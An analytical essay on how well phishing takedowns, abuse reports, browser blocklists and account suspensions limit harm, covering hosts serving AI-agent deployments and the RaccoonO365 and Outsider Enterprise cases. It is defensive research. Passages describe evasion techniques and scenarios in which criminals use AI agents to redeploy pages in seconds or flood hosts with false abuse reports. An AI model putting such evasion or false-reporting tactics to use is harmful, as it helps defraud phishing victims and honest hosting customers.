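The 33 minutes in the table is the median phishing takedown time that Netcraft, a vendor, reports for itself in *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* The article puts the industry norm at about 24 hours. Netcraft defines takedown as the initial disruption of a site, and calls complete removal, including copies on other servers, resolution. It doesn't state when its clock starts. The article urges customers to ask how long sites stayed up after someone found them, so the clock probably starts when Netcraft detects or confirms a site. If so, the 33 minutes excludes the time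 a site was online before detection.

Phishing pages on hacked servers sometimes go down and come back, so measuring to the first outage gives a shorter time than measuring to the final one. An older Netcraft post therefore reported the two separately. It gave a median availability of 2 hours and 12 minutes for the company's latest 100 takedowns, against an industry median of 5 hours and 45 minutes from APWG.

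### How many malicious sites are up at once

Uptime alone doesn't show how much phishing a host is serving. That also depends on how fast new pages appear:

live sites = deployment rate × mean uptime

If criminals put up 1,000 phishing pages a day and each lasts 6 hours on average, about 250 are live at any moment. If AI agents let them put up 4,000 a day, the host has to cut average uptime to 1.5 hours to keep about 250 live. Average uptime would then be 75% shorter, but a visitor would be just as likely to come across a phishing page.

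The formula, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds for long-run averages and requires the mean lifetime. With the mean of 54 hours from Lee and colleagues, if 1,000 new pages appeared each day, about 2,250 would be live at any time on average. Using their median instead would wrongly give about 230.

A few long-lived pages can make up most of the malicious pages online at once. Suppose 1,000 pages go up each day, of which 950 last two hours and 50 last 40 days. At any time, about 79 of the short-lived pages and 2,000 of the long-lived ones are online. Halving the uptime of the short-lived pages would remove about 40 pages from that total, while halving it for the long-lived ones would remove 1,000. A host that reports only its median uptime could ignore the long-lived pages without worsening its figure.

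### When the victims arrive

Most victims arrive early, but a count of live pages gives every hour online the same weight. The timeline from Oest and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many victims a takedown prevents at different times. About 63 percent of victims arrive in the roughly nine hours before detection, and about 37 percent in the roughly twelve hours after it. If they arrive evenly within each period, that is about 7 percent of victims per hour before detection and 3 percent per hour after it.

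| Time of removal | Share of victims prevented |
| --- | --- |
| One hour after the first victim | 93% |
| At detection, nine hours after the first victim | 37% |
| 33 minutes after detection | 35% |
| 5.5 hours after detection | 20% |
| 12 hours after detection, or later | 0% |

A host that removes pages 5.5 hours after detection, the median in *7 Days Later*, would prevent about a fifth of the harm, and probably less, because visits taper off rather than stop suddenly twelve hours after detection. A takedown after 24 hours, which Netcraft calls normal, would come after the last victim's visit. Removing pages within 33 minutes of detection would prevent 35 percent of the harm, and removing them immediately would prevent 37 percent. Detecting them eight hours sooner and removing them immediately would prevent 93 percent.

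That timeline describes an average attack, but Oest and colleagues found that the largest 10 percent of attacks drew 89 percent of the victims. The biggest campaign ran for 259 days on one hacked domain and received 145,306 visits from the company's known customers, about 560 a day. Removing the site after a month would have prevented most of those visits. Another campaign, on a free subdomain, drew 49,627 such visits in about a day. Of the 20 largest campaigns, nine lasted six days or less and three lasted more than four months. Removing a page late usually prevents little harm, but hosts still have good reason to look for old pages.

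A host can also reduce harm after the page is gone. Fraudulent transactions followed a victim's visit by 5.2 days on average, but the earliest came within an hour. During the study, the researchers reported victims' visits to the company, which could then protect the accounts. A host that finds stolen passwords in a phishing page's database could help similarly if it quickly passes them to the company.

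### Accounts that expire after an hour

Cloudflare's temporary accounts limit how long a malicious page stays online, even if no one detects or reports it. If criminals put up 1,000 pages a day, a one-hour limit keeps no more than about 42 online at once. Under that limit, they would have to put up 6,000 a day to keep 250 online.

Phishers working at the pace Oest and colleagues observed would get almost nothing from an account that lasts only an hour, because an average of 58 minutes passed between the phisher's first test of a page and the first victim's visit. But an agent can test its page in seconds and have the messages ready to send. Lee and colleagues interpret the short uptimes of fake parcel pages as a deliberately fast strategy, although quick removal would also explain them. If they are right, some phishers already work fast enough to use a one-hour page.

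The limit applies to each account, not to a whole campaign, because a redirect on another host can send visitors to a new account every hour. Most phishers already use redirects. Only 4 percent of the emails that Oest and colleagues matched to a phishing page contained the page's own address. When a campaign uses a redirect, defenders would do better to take down the redirect than any one page behind it.

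Abuse reports would usually come too late to help. In the same study, the first victim report came an average of 9.6 hours after the email campaign began, more than eight hours after a temporary page would have disappeared. Even with Netcraft's takedown time of 33 minutes, someone would have to detect the page within 27 minutes of its creation to remove it before its automatic deletion. Detecting it at minute 20 would take it offline only seven minutes early.

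Uptime studies would also mismeasure any of these pages that reached a feed. A crawler that checks pages every half hour would see an unclaimed page two or three times at most, and a page that expired before reaching a blocklist would look as if the host had removed it instantly. Cloudflare could produce much better figures, since it knows when it created and deleted each account and how many people visited.

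One drawback of automatic deletion is that it erases any stolen passwords left in the account's database, along with the record of which victims to warn, even though the criminal's agent may already have collected the passwords. Cloudflare's documentation doesn't mention keeping a copy.

Claiming the account removes the time limit. If a share *q* of malicious pages is claimed, and claimed pages last *W* hours on average, then

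mean uptime in hours = (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × *W*

Suppose that criminals claim 5 percent of their pages and that these last 54 hours. The mean lifetime of all their pages then rises from 1 hour to 3.65 hours, so at 1,000 new pages a day, about 150 are live at any time. Nearly three-quarters of those would be claimed pages. Scanning every application again when someone tries to claim it would therefore cover most of the pages that could stay up for long, and Cloudflare could delay the transfer until the scan finished without slowing any agent's test deployments.

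## What abuse reports achieve

If a criminal claims a temporary account or uses a permanent one, a malicious page can stay up until the host finds it or someone reports it. To measure the effect of reports, researchers have sent notices about some malicious sites but not others. In one trial, detailed notices about previously unreported hacked sites roughly doubled the share that were clean after 16 days. But when another team reported phishing domains that were already on public lists, the domains came down no faster.

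### Finding someone who can act

A person who finds a phishing page must work out which company can remove it. Reporters usually contact the host if the site was hacked, the registrar if a criminal registered the domain, and the company that sells the host its network capacity if the host itself is abusive, according to *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, a survey by Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues (2017). They usually find contact details in WHOIS, the public records of who holds a domain or network address.

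Those records may lead to the wrong company. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people at hosting companies and web agencies (firms that build and run websites for clients) in 11 countries. One small host in the study rents all its machines and owns no network addresses, so complaints reach it only if the company it rents from passes them on.

Site owners are even harder to reach. Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, emailed the owners and hosts of 240 hacked websites. Of the notices to owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the domain had no abuse mailbox, while only one notice to a host bounced.

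If a site is behind a CDN, an abuse report has to wait first at the CDN and then at the real host. In this experiment, Cloudflare forwarded the notices to the host and the site owner, and replied automatically with the host's abuse contact. In the second wave, nine of the infected sites were on Cloudflare's network. Four of them were clean within 16 days. These took 10 days on average, the slowest average among the ten networks with the most infections. Four sites are too few to show that forwarding caused the delay, and the nine probably include some that nobody reported.

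Forwarding an abuse report to a site's owner helps if the site was hacked, but it warns the criminal if a criminal runs the site. Reports about pages at workers.dev addresses don't need to be forwarded to a separate host because Cloudflare also hosts those pages.

### Evidence and the sender's name

Detailed abuse reports work better than minimal ones. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) took malware sites that the public had reported to the anti-malware non-profit StopBadware and randomly assigned each to receive a detailed notice, a minimal notice or none. After one day, 32 percent of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13 percent of those with no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 percent. Minimal notices did about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source didn't help.

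By these figures, it takes about six detailed notices to get one extra site clean within 16 days (1 ÷ 0.17). Nearly three-quarters of the sites that were clean by then would have been clean without a notice, so a host or takedown company that credits reports with every removal that follows them greatly overstates their effect.

Çetin and colleagues tested whether the reputation of an abuse report's sender matters. They used a private list of previously unreported sites infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked computers that spread malware and spam. They sent identical reports from a Gmail account, a university address and a StopBadware address, and left a control group of sites unreported.

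| Sender | First wave: sites | Clean after 16 days | Second wave: sites | Clean after 16 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual with a Gmail address | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

Notices from all three senders worked, and the differences between senders were not statistically significant. But the first wave had only about 20 sites per group, so it could easily have missed a real advantage for StopBadware. The second wave is better evidence that the sender's address makes little difference. Neither wave tested a sender with a long record of accurate reports. Çetin and colleagues point out that many providers work with trusted reporters, and that some act on those reporters' notices automatically.

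Most of the hosts that Stivala and colleagues interviewed likewise said they judge a report by its technical evidence, such as logs or a demonstration of the problem, though a random-looking email address makes some of them check more closely. The hosts generally dealt promptly with reports from established security companies such as Netcraft.

Reporters often can't tell whether a notice has worked. Çetin and colleagues wrote to 480 contacts, of whom 89 replied, and only 11 of those replies came from a person. Within four days, contacts who replied personally had cleaned up 64 percent of their sites, those who sent automatic replies had cleaned up 43 percent, and those who never answered had cleaned up 29 percent. But by day 16, this last group had cleaned up 48 percent.

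### Triage and verification

An average-sized host can receive thousands of abuse reports a day, according to Jhaveri and colleagues. In the interviews, larger companies usually had an abuse department, while at small ones a single employee might handle everything. Few had written procedures, so decisions often depended on who opened the report. Several companies said their prices were too low to pay for much time on each report.

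Almost all of the interviewees said they would remove phishing or malware if there was evidence of it, but most forwarded reports of insecure software to the customer because they considered the customer's code outside their responsibility. A legitimate but insecure application built by an AI agent would probably get the same treatment, and the host might act only after someone had broken in. However, these are the companies' own descriptions of what they do, and the interviews were mainly about vulnerabilities, not phishing.

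Cloudflare automates most of this work for content it hosts, but about 28,000 phishing reports in the second half of 2025, or 155 a day, presumably still needed a person. These may go into the same queue as its other non-automated reports, which take a median of 154 hours.

The host needs to confirm that the page is harmful before acting, and attackers try to prevent this. In the first Asprox wave, hacked sites delivered a malicious file. In the second, most of the harmful content appeared only to visitors who used the exact link from the phishing email, and everyone else saw an error message. Çetin and colleagues attribute the second wave's lower cleanup rates to this evasion. A useful report therefore includes the complete link and details of how the reporter reached the page, such as their country and browser.

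Some hosting companies act on abuse reports without verifying them. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rented space at 22 hosting companies, broke into their own websites and reported them 25 days later. About half of the companies didn't respond, and most of the others suspended the site. The researchers also sent false reports, and three companies suspended the account or warned the customer without evidence of a compromise.

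### Reports to free website builders

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) is the largest test of abuse reports about pages on platform subdomains. Over six months, the study's software found 31,405 phishing pages that people had shared on Twitter and Facebook. The pages were on 17 free hosting services, such as Weebly and Wix. The software immediately reported each page to its hosting service with the full address, a screenshot and the name of the imitated organisation, then checked every ten minutes whether the page was still up.

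The services removed 29 percent of the pages, in a median time of 9 hours and 43 minutes. Of the same number of phishing pages on other hosting, 77.5 percent were removed, in a median time of 3 hours and 47 minutes. The study is unclear about whether the researchers reported those pages too. One likely reason for the gap is that registrars can act against a phisher's own domain but not against a single platform subdomain.

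| Service | Phishing pages | Removed | Median time to removal | Reports answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wix | 2,338 | 64.6% | 2 h 16 min | 65.3% |
| 000webhost | 5,934 | 59.0% | 45 min | 82.7% |
| Weebly | 7,031 | 58.6% | 1 h 39 min | 71.6% |
| Zoho Forms | 498 | 24.6% | 7 h 11 min | 70.4% |
| Squareup | 1,736 | 18.8% | 10 h 11 min | 23.7% |
| GitHub Pages | 942 | 9.2% | 14 or 21 h | 37.4% |
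| Blogspot | 3,156 | 8.5% | 6 h 51 min | 28.3% |
| SharePoint | 2,181 | 7.6% | 5 h 7 min | None |
| Firebase | 1,416 | 7.2% | 14 or 21 h | None |
| WordPress | 786 | 5.1% | 20 h 50 min | None |

The study swaps the times for GitHub Pages and Firebase between its text and its table. The table's last column also combines two kinds of answer, since the first four services followed up on the reports they answered, while Squareup, GitHub Pages and Blogspot only acknowledged receiving them.

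Removal rates differed widely between services. Wix, 000webhost and Weebly hosted about half of the pages and removed 60 percent of them, while the other 14 services together removed about 10 percent of theirs. (The figures for individual services give an overall rate of 34 percent, not 29, and the study doesn't explain the difference.) Zoho Forms answered 70 percent of reports but removed only a quarter of the pages.

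The median removal times are misleading for the slower services because they include only the pages that came down. More than nine in ten reported SharePoint pages were still up when observation ended, although SharePoint's median of 5 hours is shorter than Squareup's 10. Even at Weebly, only about 29 percent of all reported pages were gone after 1 hour and 39 minutes.

Saha Roy and colleagues suggest that services with low removal rates take reports less seriously, but the services also hosted different kinds of pages. About a quarter of the Google Sites pages contained only a button leading to a phishing page elsewhere, and 54 percent of the SharePoint pages delivered malicious downloads. A service employee who opened one of these pages would see no login form. The software sent its reports automatically, so some probably concerned legitimate pages. Because it reported every page it found,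 we can't tell from the study how many the services would have removed without a report.

GitHub Pages and Firebase are probably the closest of these services to today's agentic hosts, since developers use them to publish their own code. Both removed fewer than one page in ten. The researchers excluded Netlify because they classed it as a different kind of service. The results are also several years old, so they don't show how Netlify, Vercel or Cloudflare respond now.

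### The registrar test that found no effect

Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars as part of the INFERMAL project, using NetBeacon Reporter, a service that sends each report to the appropriate company. The reported domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes after blocklisting, compared with 61 minutes for those they didn't report.

Nosyk and colleagues suggest that the registrars already knew about the domains. Every domain came from APWG, PhishTank or OpenPhish, three widely used phishing feeds, and registrars may subscribe to these or receive reports from people who do. This would explain why the Asprox notices worked, since they came from a private list and gave the hosts new information. It also fits Vasek and Moore's finding that a second notice added nothing.

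Excluding domains that were not suspended within a month could also have hidden an effect of reporting. Suppose a registrar suspends 60 of 100 unreported domains after one hour and ignores the other 40. With reports, it suspends the same 60 after one hour and 20 more after three hours. Reporting has halved the number left online, but the average uptime of the suspended domains rises from 1 hour to 1.5 hours. Counting only suspended domains would therefore make reports appear to slow removal.

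The result therefore shows that an extra report does little for a listed domain that the registrar was going to suspend anyway. It provides much less evidence about registrars that ignore feeds, or about new platform subdomains that no feed has listed.

### Who has a reason to report

Most malicious pages harm neither the host nor the people best placed to find them, so reporting depends on someone having a motive. A bank wants to protect its customers and its name, and usually pays a specialist company to find and report pages that imitate it. Volunteers and researchers report pages out of principle or for their work. Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that banks pursued phishing pages more vigorously than sites that recruited people to launder the stolen money. The recruitment sites also cost banks money, but they didn't use a bank's name. For the same reason, there may be no company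 paying to remove an AI-built fake shop with an invented brand.

Companies that do have a motive may still keep what they know from one another. Moore and Clayton compared six months of phishing feeds from several sources, including two takedown companies that competed for banks' business. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore says the company contracted to protect a bank didn't know about more than a third of the pages imitating that bank. According to CircleID, pages the company learned of late lasted two days longer on average, and pages it never found lasted five days longer.

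These gaps help explain why takedown companies claimed to remove pages within hours while the researchers measured average lifetimes of days, a puzzle Clayton discusses in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (Light Blue Touchpaper). Moore and Clayton estimated that failing to share put an extra $326 million a year at risk, using a model they described as "rough and ready" (both quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008).

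Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* proposed that the companies exchange their raw lists before checking them, so that each could verify only the pages imitating its own clients. The companies had refused to share for competitive reasons, because each sold its own list as part of its service. APWG now runs an exchange for such data, but these measurements date from 2008 and can't show how large the gaps are today.

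Hosts have a weak motive to act on abuse reports. Phishing rarely damages their own systems, and each call from a confused customer costs them money (8 to 16 euros, according to internet providers interviewed in 2008). A stronger motive is the risk that blocklists will cut off their other customers.

### Forms, trusted reporters and shared feeds

Hosts could make reporting much faster by accepting reports that software can read. The reporting software used by Saha Roy and colleagues had to fill in each service's form in a web browser, because none of the services accepted reports through an API. One large company interviewed by Stivala and colleagues already receives mainly machine-readable reports, as a paid service. A host that lets agents open accounts with one API call could accept abuse reports the same way. It could require the full address, the time, the country and browser used, a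 screenshot, and the place where the page sends stolen data.

Trusted reporter schemes also carry over to agentic hosts, provided that reporters earn trust through accuracy. KPN, a Dutch internet provider, formally gives priority to "trusted complainers", according to Çetin and colleagues. An agentic host could track each reporter's accuracy, immediately hide pages that reliable reporters flag, and check them afterwards.

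Shared feeds let hosts collect reports about their own customers instead of waiting for emails. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) studied one such arrangement, in which StopBadware sent malware addresses to hosting companies that asked for them. But feeds cover platform subdomains poorly. APWG's exchange listed 33 percent of phishing pages on free website builders, typically after about nine hours, compared with 48 percent of those on other hosting. One reason is that a page on a subdomain shares the platform's security certificate, so it doesn't appear in the public certificate logs that many phishing scanners watch.

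An agentic host is therefore more likely to first learn of a page from a direct report than a registrar is to first learn of a listed domain that way. Reporting to agentic hosts should achieve more than it did in the INFERMAL test, as long as the hosts read the reports.

### When agents write both the sites and the reports

An agent can write a detailed abuse report in seconds, with a screenshot, a technical explanation and the correct contact address. This removes much of the work that keeps people from reporting. An agent that comes across a phishing page while browsing could report it before its user notices anything wrong. None of the experiments above tested reports written by agents, so their effect can only be inferred from how hosts treat reports from people.

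Detail will probably become a weaker sign that an abuse report is true. When Vasek and Moore ran their trial, someone who described an infection in detail had usually looked at it. A language model can write an equally convincing description of an infection that doesn't exist. Three of 22 hosts acted on false reports in the earlier experiment, so a dishonest business could use an agent to send complaints about a competitor to every company that serves the competitor's website. Some countries' laws also protect hosts from liability only if they act once notified, which gives hosts a reason to remove content before checking the report.

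The number of false reports matters even if a host checks every report. Suppose a host receives 1,000 reports a day and 690 are correct, in line with the 69 percent that Cloudflare acted on in late 2025. If agents increase the number of wrong reports from 310 to 3,100, only 18 percent of reports are correct, and checking them all at two minutes each would take 126 hours a day instead of 33. If the host instead uses a scanner with a 1 percent false alarm rate to decide automatically, it would suspend about 31 honest customers a day instead of three. The real number could be higher, because a malicious reporter would choose honest pages that look suspicious, such as those with a login form.

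A host could defend itself against false reports by asking for steps it can repeat instead of a description. For example, a reporter might write that the page at a certain address, opened from Germany on a phone, sends whatever a visitor types to a particular Telegram channel. The host's software can open the page the same way, enter an invented password and check where the password is sent. A false report would fail this test however well an agent wrote it. The host should also count many similar reports about one page as one, because a single agent can send hundreds under different names.

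If the host forwards a complaint to the customer and waits for an answer, the agent running the malicious site could read the complaint and replace the page with something harmless before anyone checks. The host can get around this by saving each version the customer deploys and testing the one that was live when the reporter saw the page. If the page loads its harmful content from another server, though, the saved version may no longer show it.

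Agents could make notices much more effective for honest customers. Stivala and colleagues found that hosts leave insecure software for its owners to fix, though owners often lack the skill. In the Asprox experiment, owners who opened the researchers' cleanup instructions cleaned up no faster than those who didn't. A coding agent that built an application could read a notice about a security flaw, repair the code and redeploy it, perhaps within minutes. But the host needs a way to reach the agent or its user, so this wouldn't work for unclaimed temporary accounts.

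## Browser warnings, account suspension and redeployment

Responses to a confirmed malicious page differ mainly in how much they force the criminal to replace. A browser warning leaves the page running. Removing the page destroys one copy, which an AI agent can replace in seconds. Broader responses take away accounts, servers and sales channels, but take much longer to organise.

| Response | Who can do it | Speed | What it stops | What the criminal must replace |
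| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist entry | Browser makers and other list operators | About one to three hours after a report, in tests | Visits from software that uses the list | One address |
| Removing one page | The host | Minutes to weeks | All visits to that copy | One copy |
| Suspending the account | The host | As fast as removing a page | Everything in the account | The account, its stored data and any domains in it |
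| Suspending all linked accounts | The host | Days, plus the time to find the links | The whole campaign at that host | Every account, and whatever connected them |
| Seizing the operator's infrastructure | Courts and police, with help from companies | 14 months in the RaccoonO365 case below | The service, for all its criminal customers | Servers, domains, payment and sales channels |

A host can suspend an account as quickly as it can remove a page. Suspension does more damage to the criminal if the account is permanent, because the account may contain other phishing pages, stolen passwords and the token that the agent uses to deploy. A temporary Cloudflare account would have disappeared within the hour anyway.

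### How fast browser blocklists react

Blocklisting a site doesn't require the host's cooperation and can protect most potential victims at once. Google Safe Browsing, the list used by Chrome, Safari and Firefox, covered about 80 percent of desktop users and 92 percent of mobile users at the end of 2019, according to *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), a controlled test of how quickly blocklists react.

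The researchers first monitored real PayPal phishing pages and reported any that weren't yet on a blocklist. They then studied the pages still unlisted two hours later to learn how those pages evaded detection. With PayPal's permission, they put up 2,862 harmless imitations over nine months, reported them, and checked when Safe Browsing, Microsoft's SmartScreen and the Opera browser's list began to trigger warnings for visitors.

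Pages that did not try to hide got onto the lists in as little as 55 minutes on average. Pages with common evasion techniques took up to 2 hours and 58 minutes on average and were up to 19 percent less likely to be listed at all. Even a link shortener, which forwards visitors from a different address, delayed listing. Some pages with JavaScript that reacted to the visitor's behaviour were never listed. The researchers estimate that a delay of this length can mean up to 20 percent more victims.

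Blocklists didn't add pages much faster when the domain had already hosted phishing. Evasive pages on reused domains still took up to 1 hour and 20 minutes longer to be listed than plain ones. Mobile browsers gave fewer warnings than desktop ones, which matters for phishing by text message.

These delays are probably shorter than those for real phishing pages, because the researchers reported every page themselves, whereas a list operator normally has to discover a page before checking it. Even the shortest average delay would be of little use against a page on a temporary Cloudflare account, which would expire five minutes after that delay had passed.

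The experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and newer studies have been narrower. In tests for *PhishLang* (2024), a detector that runs on the user's device, Safe Browsing's detection of pages with JavaScript evasion rose from 35 to 73 percent, and SmartScreen's detection of pages that hid by altering their own structure rose from 18 to 86 percent. The researchers say their detector helped close these gaps. The starting figures suggest that evasion still worked well against browser warnings in 2024.

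The newest comparison covers the shared feeds that many security tools use, not the browser lists. Lim and colleagues found that APWG's feed usually listed a phishing domain first. Other feeds listed the same domain after a median delay of between 2.3 days (PhishStats) and 4.4 days (PhishTank). The mean delays were between 142 and 258 days, probably because some domains were used for phishing again long after APWG first listed them. A company that relies on a single slower feed may learn of a domain after most of its victims have visited.

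### Why blocklists work poorly for platform subdomains

Browser warnings are much less effective when the phishing page is on a free subdomain. Saha Roy and colleagues found that Safe Browsing listed 18.4 percent of phishing pages on free website builders, in a median of six hours, compared with 74.2 percent of those on other hosting, in a median of 51 minutes.

One reason is that each new subdomain starts with a clean record and benefits from its parent domain's good one. Many detectors treat recently registered domains as suspicious, but the records for a page on a free builder show the age of the builder's domain. The phishing pages on free builders in the study had a median domain age of 13.7 years, compared with 71 days for ordinary phishing sites. About 89 percent were on services that provide a .com address, which phishers would otherwise have to buy. Scanners that look for new pages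 in search results rarely find these sites. Google had indexed only 4.1 percent of an earlier set of about 25,000, and 44.7 percent contained a tag to keep them out of search engines.

A list operator could block a whole shared domain such as workers.dev, which would stop every current and future phishing page on it but also put a warning in front of every legitimate application there. Google seems to avoid this. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that lure readers into clicking a link and checked their addresses against Safe Browsing daily for 17 months. Safe Browsing listed only 0.4 percent of the addresses, and almost none of those were on well-known hosting services. Google may hold these PDFs to a different standard from phishing pages, because they don't contain login forms themselves.

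An address at workers.dev contains both the account's name and the script's, so a blocklist operator can block every script in an account without affecting other customers. Cloudflare published a sample of 100 addresses from the RaccoonO365 phishing service, and 23 of them are account names at workers.dev. Blocking by account name works well against a criminal who keeps an account for months, but it does little against an agent that opens a new temporary account for each copy.

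### When an agent puts the page back

In the Cofense article on Vercel, DeHarty writes that nothing stops a phisher whose page has been removed from making a new one, since there is no server to rebuild. DeHarty gives no figures for how often phishers return. The article describes a person making the new page, but an agent could do it unattended.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes the value of removing pages. Suppose the host removes each copy after *T* hours and the criminal takes *R* hours to replace it. The criminal then has a working page for this share of the time:

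share of time online = *T* ÷ (*T* + *R*)

| Host removes each copy after | Replacement takes 8 hours | Replacement takes 1 hour | Replacement takes 1 minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 hours | 41% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 33 minutes | 6% | 35% | 97% |
| 5 minutes | 1% | 8% | 83% |

A host that cuts its removal time from 5.5 hours to 33 minutes reduces the share of time a phishing page is online from 41 to 6 percent, if the phisher sleeps for eight hours before noticing the removal and replacing the page. The same improvement makes almost no difference if an AI agent replaces the page in a minute. Even if the host removed every copy within five minutes, the phisher would still have a working page most of the time.

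The calculation assumes that victims can find the new copy. A replacement on a new account has a new address, so the criminal needs a redirect that survives each removal or has to send new messages. Messages are much harder to send instantly than a page is to deploy.

The agent also has to notice that its page has been taken down. It can check the address every few seconds, but a host could hide the takedown by cloaking, as phishers do. The host could keep showing the page to requests that use the account's token or come from the agent's network address, and show everyone else a warning. A careful agent would check from another network, but the criminal would lose some time before it did.

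### Removing the copies together

If a criminal can replace a removed copy in seconds, a host gains more by using that copy to find the others. Suppose an agent keeps 50 copies online at once, and scanners or victims discover each one independently after an average of 10 hours. If the host removes only the copies that are discovered, they spend a total of 500 hours online. If the host removes all 50 as soon as one is discovered, the first discovery comes after an average of 12 minutes (10 hours ÷ 50), and the total falls to 10 hours.

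This works less well if some copies have no visible connection to the rest. If the host can link only 40 of the 50 copies, the other 10 still last 10 hours each and account for 100 of the 110 total hours. A criminal therefore gains a lot by keeping a few copies separate, though this means giving them different code, accounts, payment details and destinations for stolen data.

The links also help a host block later copies. If it knows where the removed pages sent stolen passwords, it can refuse any new deployment that sends data to the same place. The criminal's agent must then change the destination before redeploying.

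Some parts of a malicious operation are much easier to change than others. An agent can rewrite a page or open another temporary account almost for free, but a new payment card or stolen Stripe account costs money. Software that many criminals rent from one supplier is even harder to change, because customers can't alter the supplier's part of it.

Researchers have also begun to automate the search for related pages. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system of several AI agents that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to identify the rest of the campaign. In at least half of the campaigns, the rules matched every address the researchers already knew. The rules also found 77,391 addresses that weren't in the original data, an average of 751 per campaign. For 80.5 percent of these, at least one of the 90 security engines on the scanning service VirusTotal later flagged the address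 as malicious.

The researchers treat the other 15,070 as phishing pages that had evaded the scanners, but some may be legitimate pages that the rules matched by mistake. A single engine is also a weak standard, and Saha Roy and colleagues, using the same service, required two before calling an address phishing. A mistaken rule could do a lot of damage because it applies to every page it matches, so a host would want to test each rule on its honest customers' pages before suspending anyone.

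### RaccoonO365

In September 2025, for example, a host went from acting against single pages to acting against a whole operation, RaccoonO365, which sold phishing kits for stealing Microsoft 365 logins at $355 for 30 days. Microsoft says criminals used the kits to steal at least 5,000 logins in 94 countries, and that each customer could enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the operators used its free accounts to place scripts between the victims and the phishing servers. The scripts ran on Cloudflare Workers, the same service that agents use for temporary deployments. They turned away visitors from at least 17 security services and passed everyone else on to the hidden servers. The operators could send the traffic to a different campaign by changing one variable. They set up their first cluster of scripts in December 2024 and added two more by July 2025.

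At first, Cloudflare acted on individual complaints and dealt with domains as it identified them, but it eventually decided this wasn't enough. It then used patterns in the account signups, which it doesn't describe, to find the rest of the operation on its network, including dozens of Workers accounts. Between 2 and 8 September it banned the domains, put warning pages in front of them, shut down the scripts and suspended the accounts.

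Microsoft handled the investigation and the legal action. *Inside the takedown of RaccoonO365* explains that Microsoft's investigators bought a kit for about $400 in bitcoin and used it to phish themselves, which showed them how the service worked and which network addresses the criminals used. They traced the payment to a cryptocurrency exchange in Nigeria. Cloudflare helped them find the main domain, on a server in Germany, and hundreds of domains that RaccoonO365's customers were using. A US court then allowed Microsoft to seize 338 websites, 14 months after the company first noticed RaccoonO365 in July 2024.

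The operators had already told subscribers that they were on a "mission to break free from Cloudflare", although their new system still relied partly on Workers. On 5 September they announced a "rebirth", shut down the old links and told subscribers to move to a new plan. The Telegram group was still active when Microsoft announced the seizure later that month, according to The Record's *Microsoft, Cloudflare disrupt RaccoonO365 credential stealing tool*. Microsoft said it expected the operators to try to rebuild and would take further legal steps if they did.

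The arrests probably did more lasting harm to the operation. In December 2025, Nigerian police detained a man accused of developing the kit, according to The Record's *Nigeria arrests suspected RaccoonO365 phishing kit developer on tip from Microsoft, FBI*. Police said he had hosted fake login pages on Cloudflare using stolen or fraudulently obtained email credentials. If so, the email addresses on those accounts would have led investigators to the wrong people, while the sign-up patterns still connected the accounts. Microsoft later said the police had also arrested the man it originally named as the leader.

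Neither Microsoft nor Cloudflare gives a count of RaccoonO365 pages or stolen logins after September 2025. The operators lost their domains, their Cloudflare accounts and the use of links in messages already sent, but there is no public measure of how much phishing this prevented.

### Outsider Enterprise

Outsider Enterprise, a China-based phishing service, is closer to the AI-built sites that agentic hosts have to deal with. Its kit cost as little as $88 a week. According to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*, it gave customers step-by-step instructions for using Google's Gemini and other AI tools to write custom phishing pages. *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* (James, 2026) reports that the FBI connects the kit to 3.87 million stolen cards.

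Google sued the group on 12 June 2026, and the FBI announced Operation Ghost Hook, a joint action with Google and the network company Lumen. The FBI seized the domains of the group's main administrative servers, a Shopify storefront and about $100,000 from its payment wallets. It also took over thousands of phishing domains registered through US providers. Visitors to those domains then saw an FBI notice, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI, Google Dismantle ‘Outsider Enterprise’ Phishing Service*. The FBI also used one of the group's Telegram bots to gather information about its customers.

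Google had counted about 9,000 fake websites and more than a million addresses, or roughly 110 addresses per site, so a blocklist that added addresses one at a time would need about 110 entries to match the effect of one domain seizure. A large group may still have more domains than any one action can reach. Krebs on Security (2025) cites an estimate that a different text-message phishing operation, the Smishing Triad, had about 25,000 domains active in any eight-day period.

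The kit stayed in use after the action, as *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports. Three weeks later, the security company Group-IB received a text impersonating Singapore's transport authority, with a link to an Outsider page, and it found more than 700 new pages within a month of the lawsuit. However, Group-IB's own figures allow very different conclusions about how badly the FBI damaged the kit.

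| Comparison | Before the action | In the month afterwards | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pages | 100,000 in six months, or about 16,700 a month | 700 | 96% fewer |
| Domains, if Group-IB found the earlier ones over six months | 10,000, or about 1,700 a month | 700 | 58% fewer |
| Domains, if it found them over the kit's first 35 months | 10,000, or about 290 a month | 700 | More than doubled |

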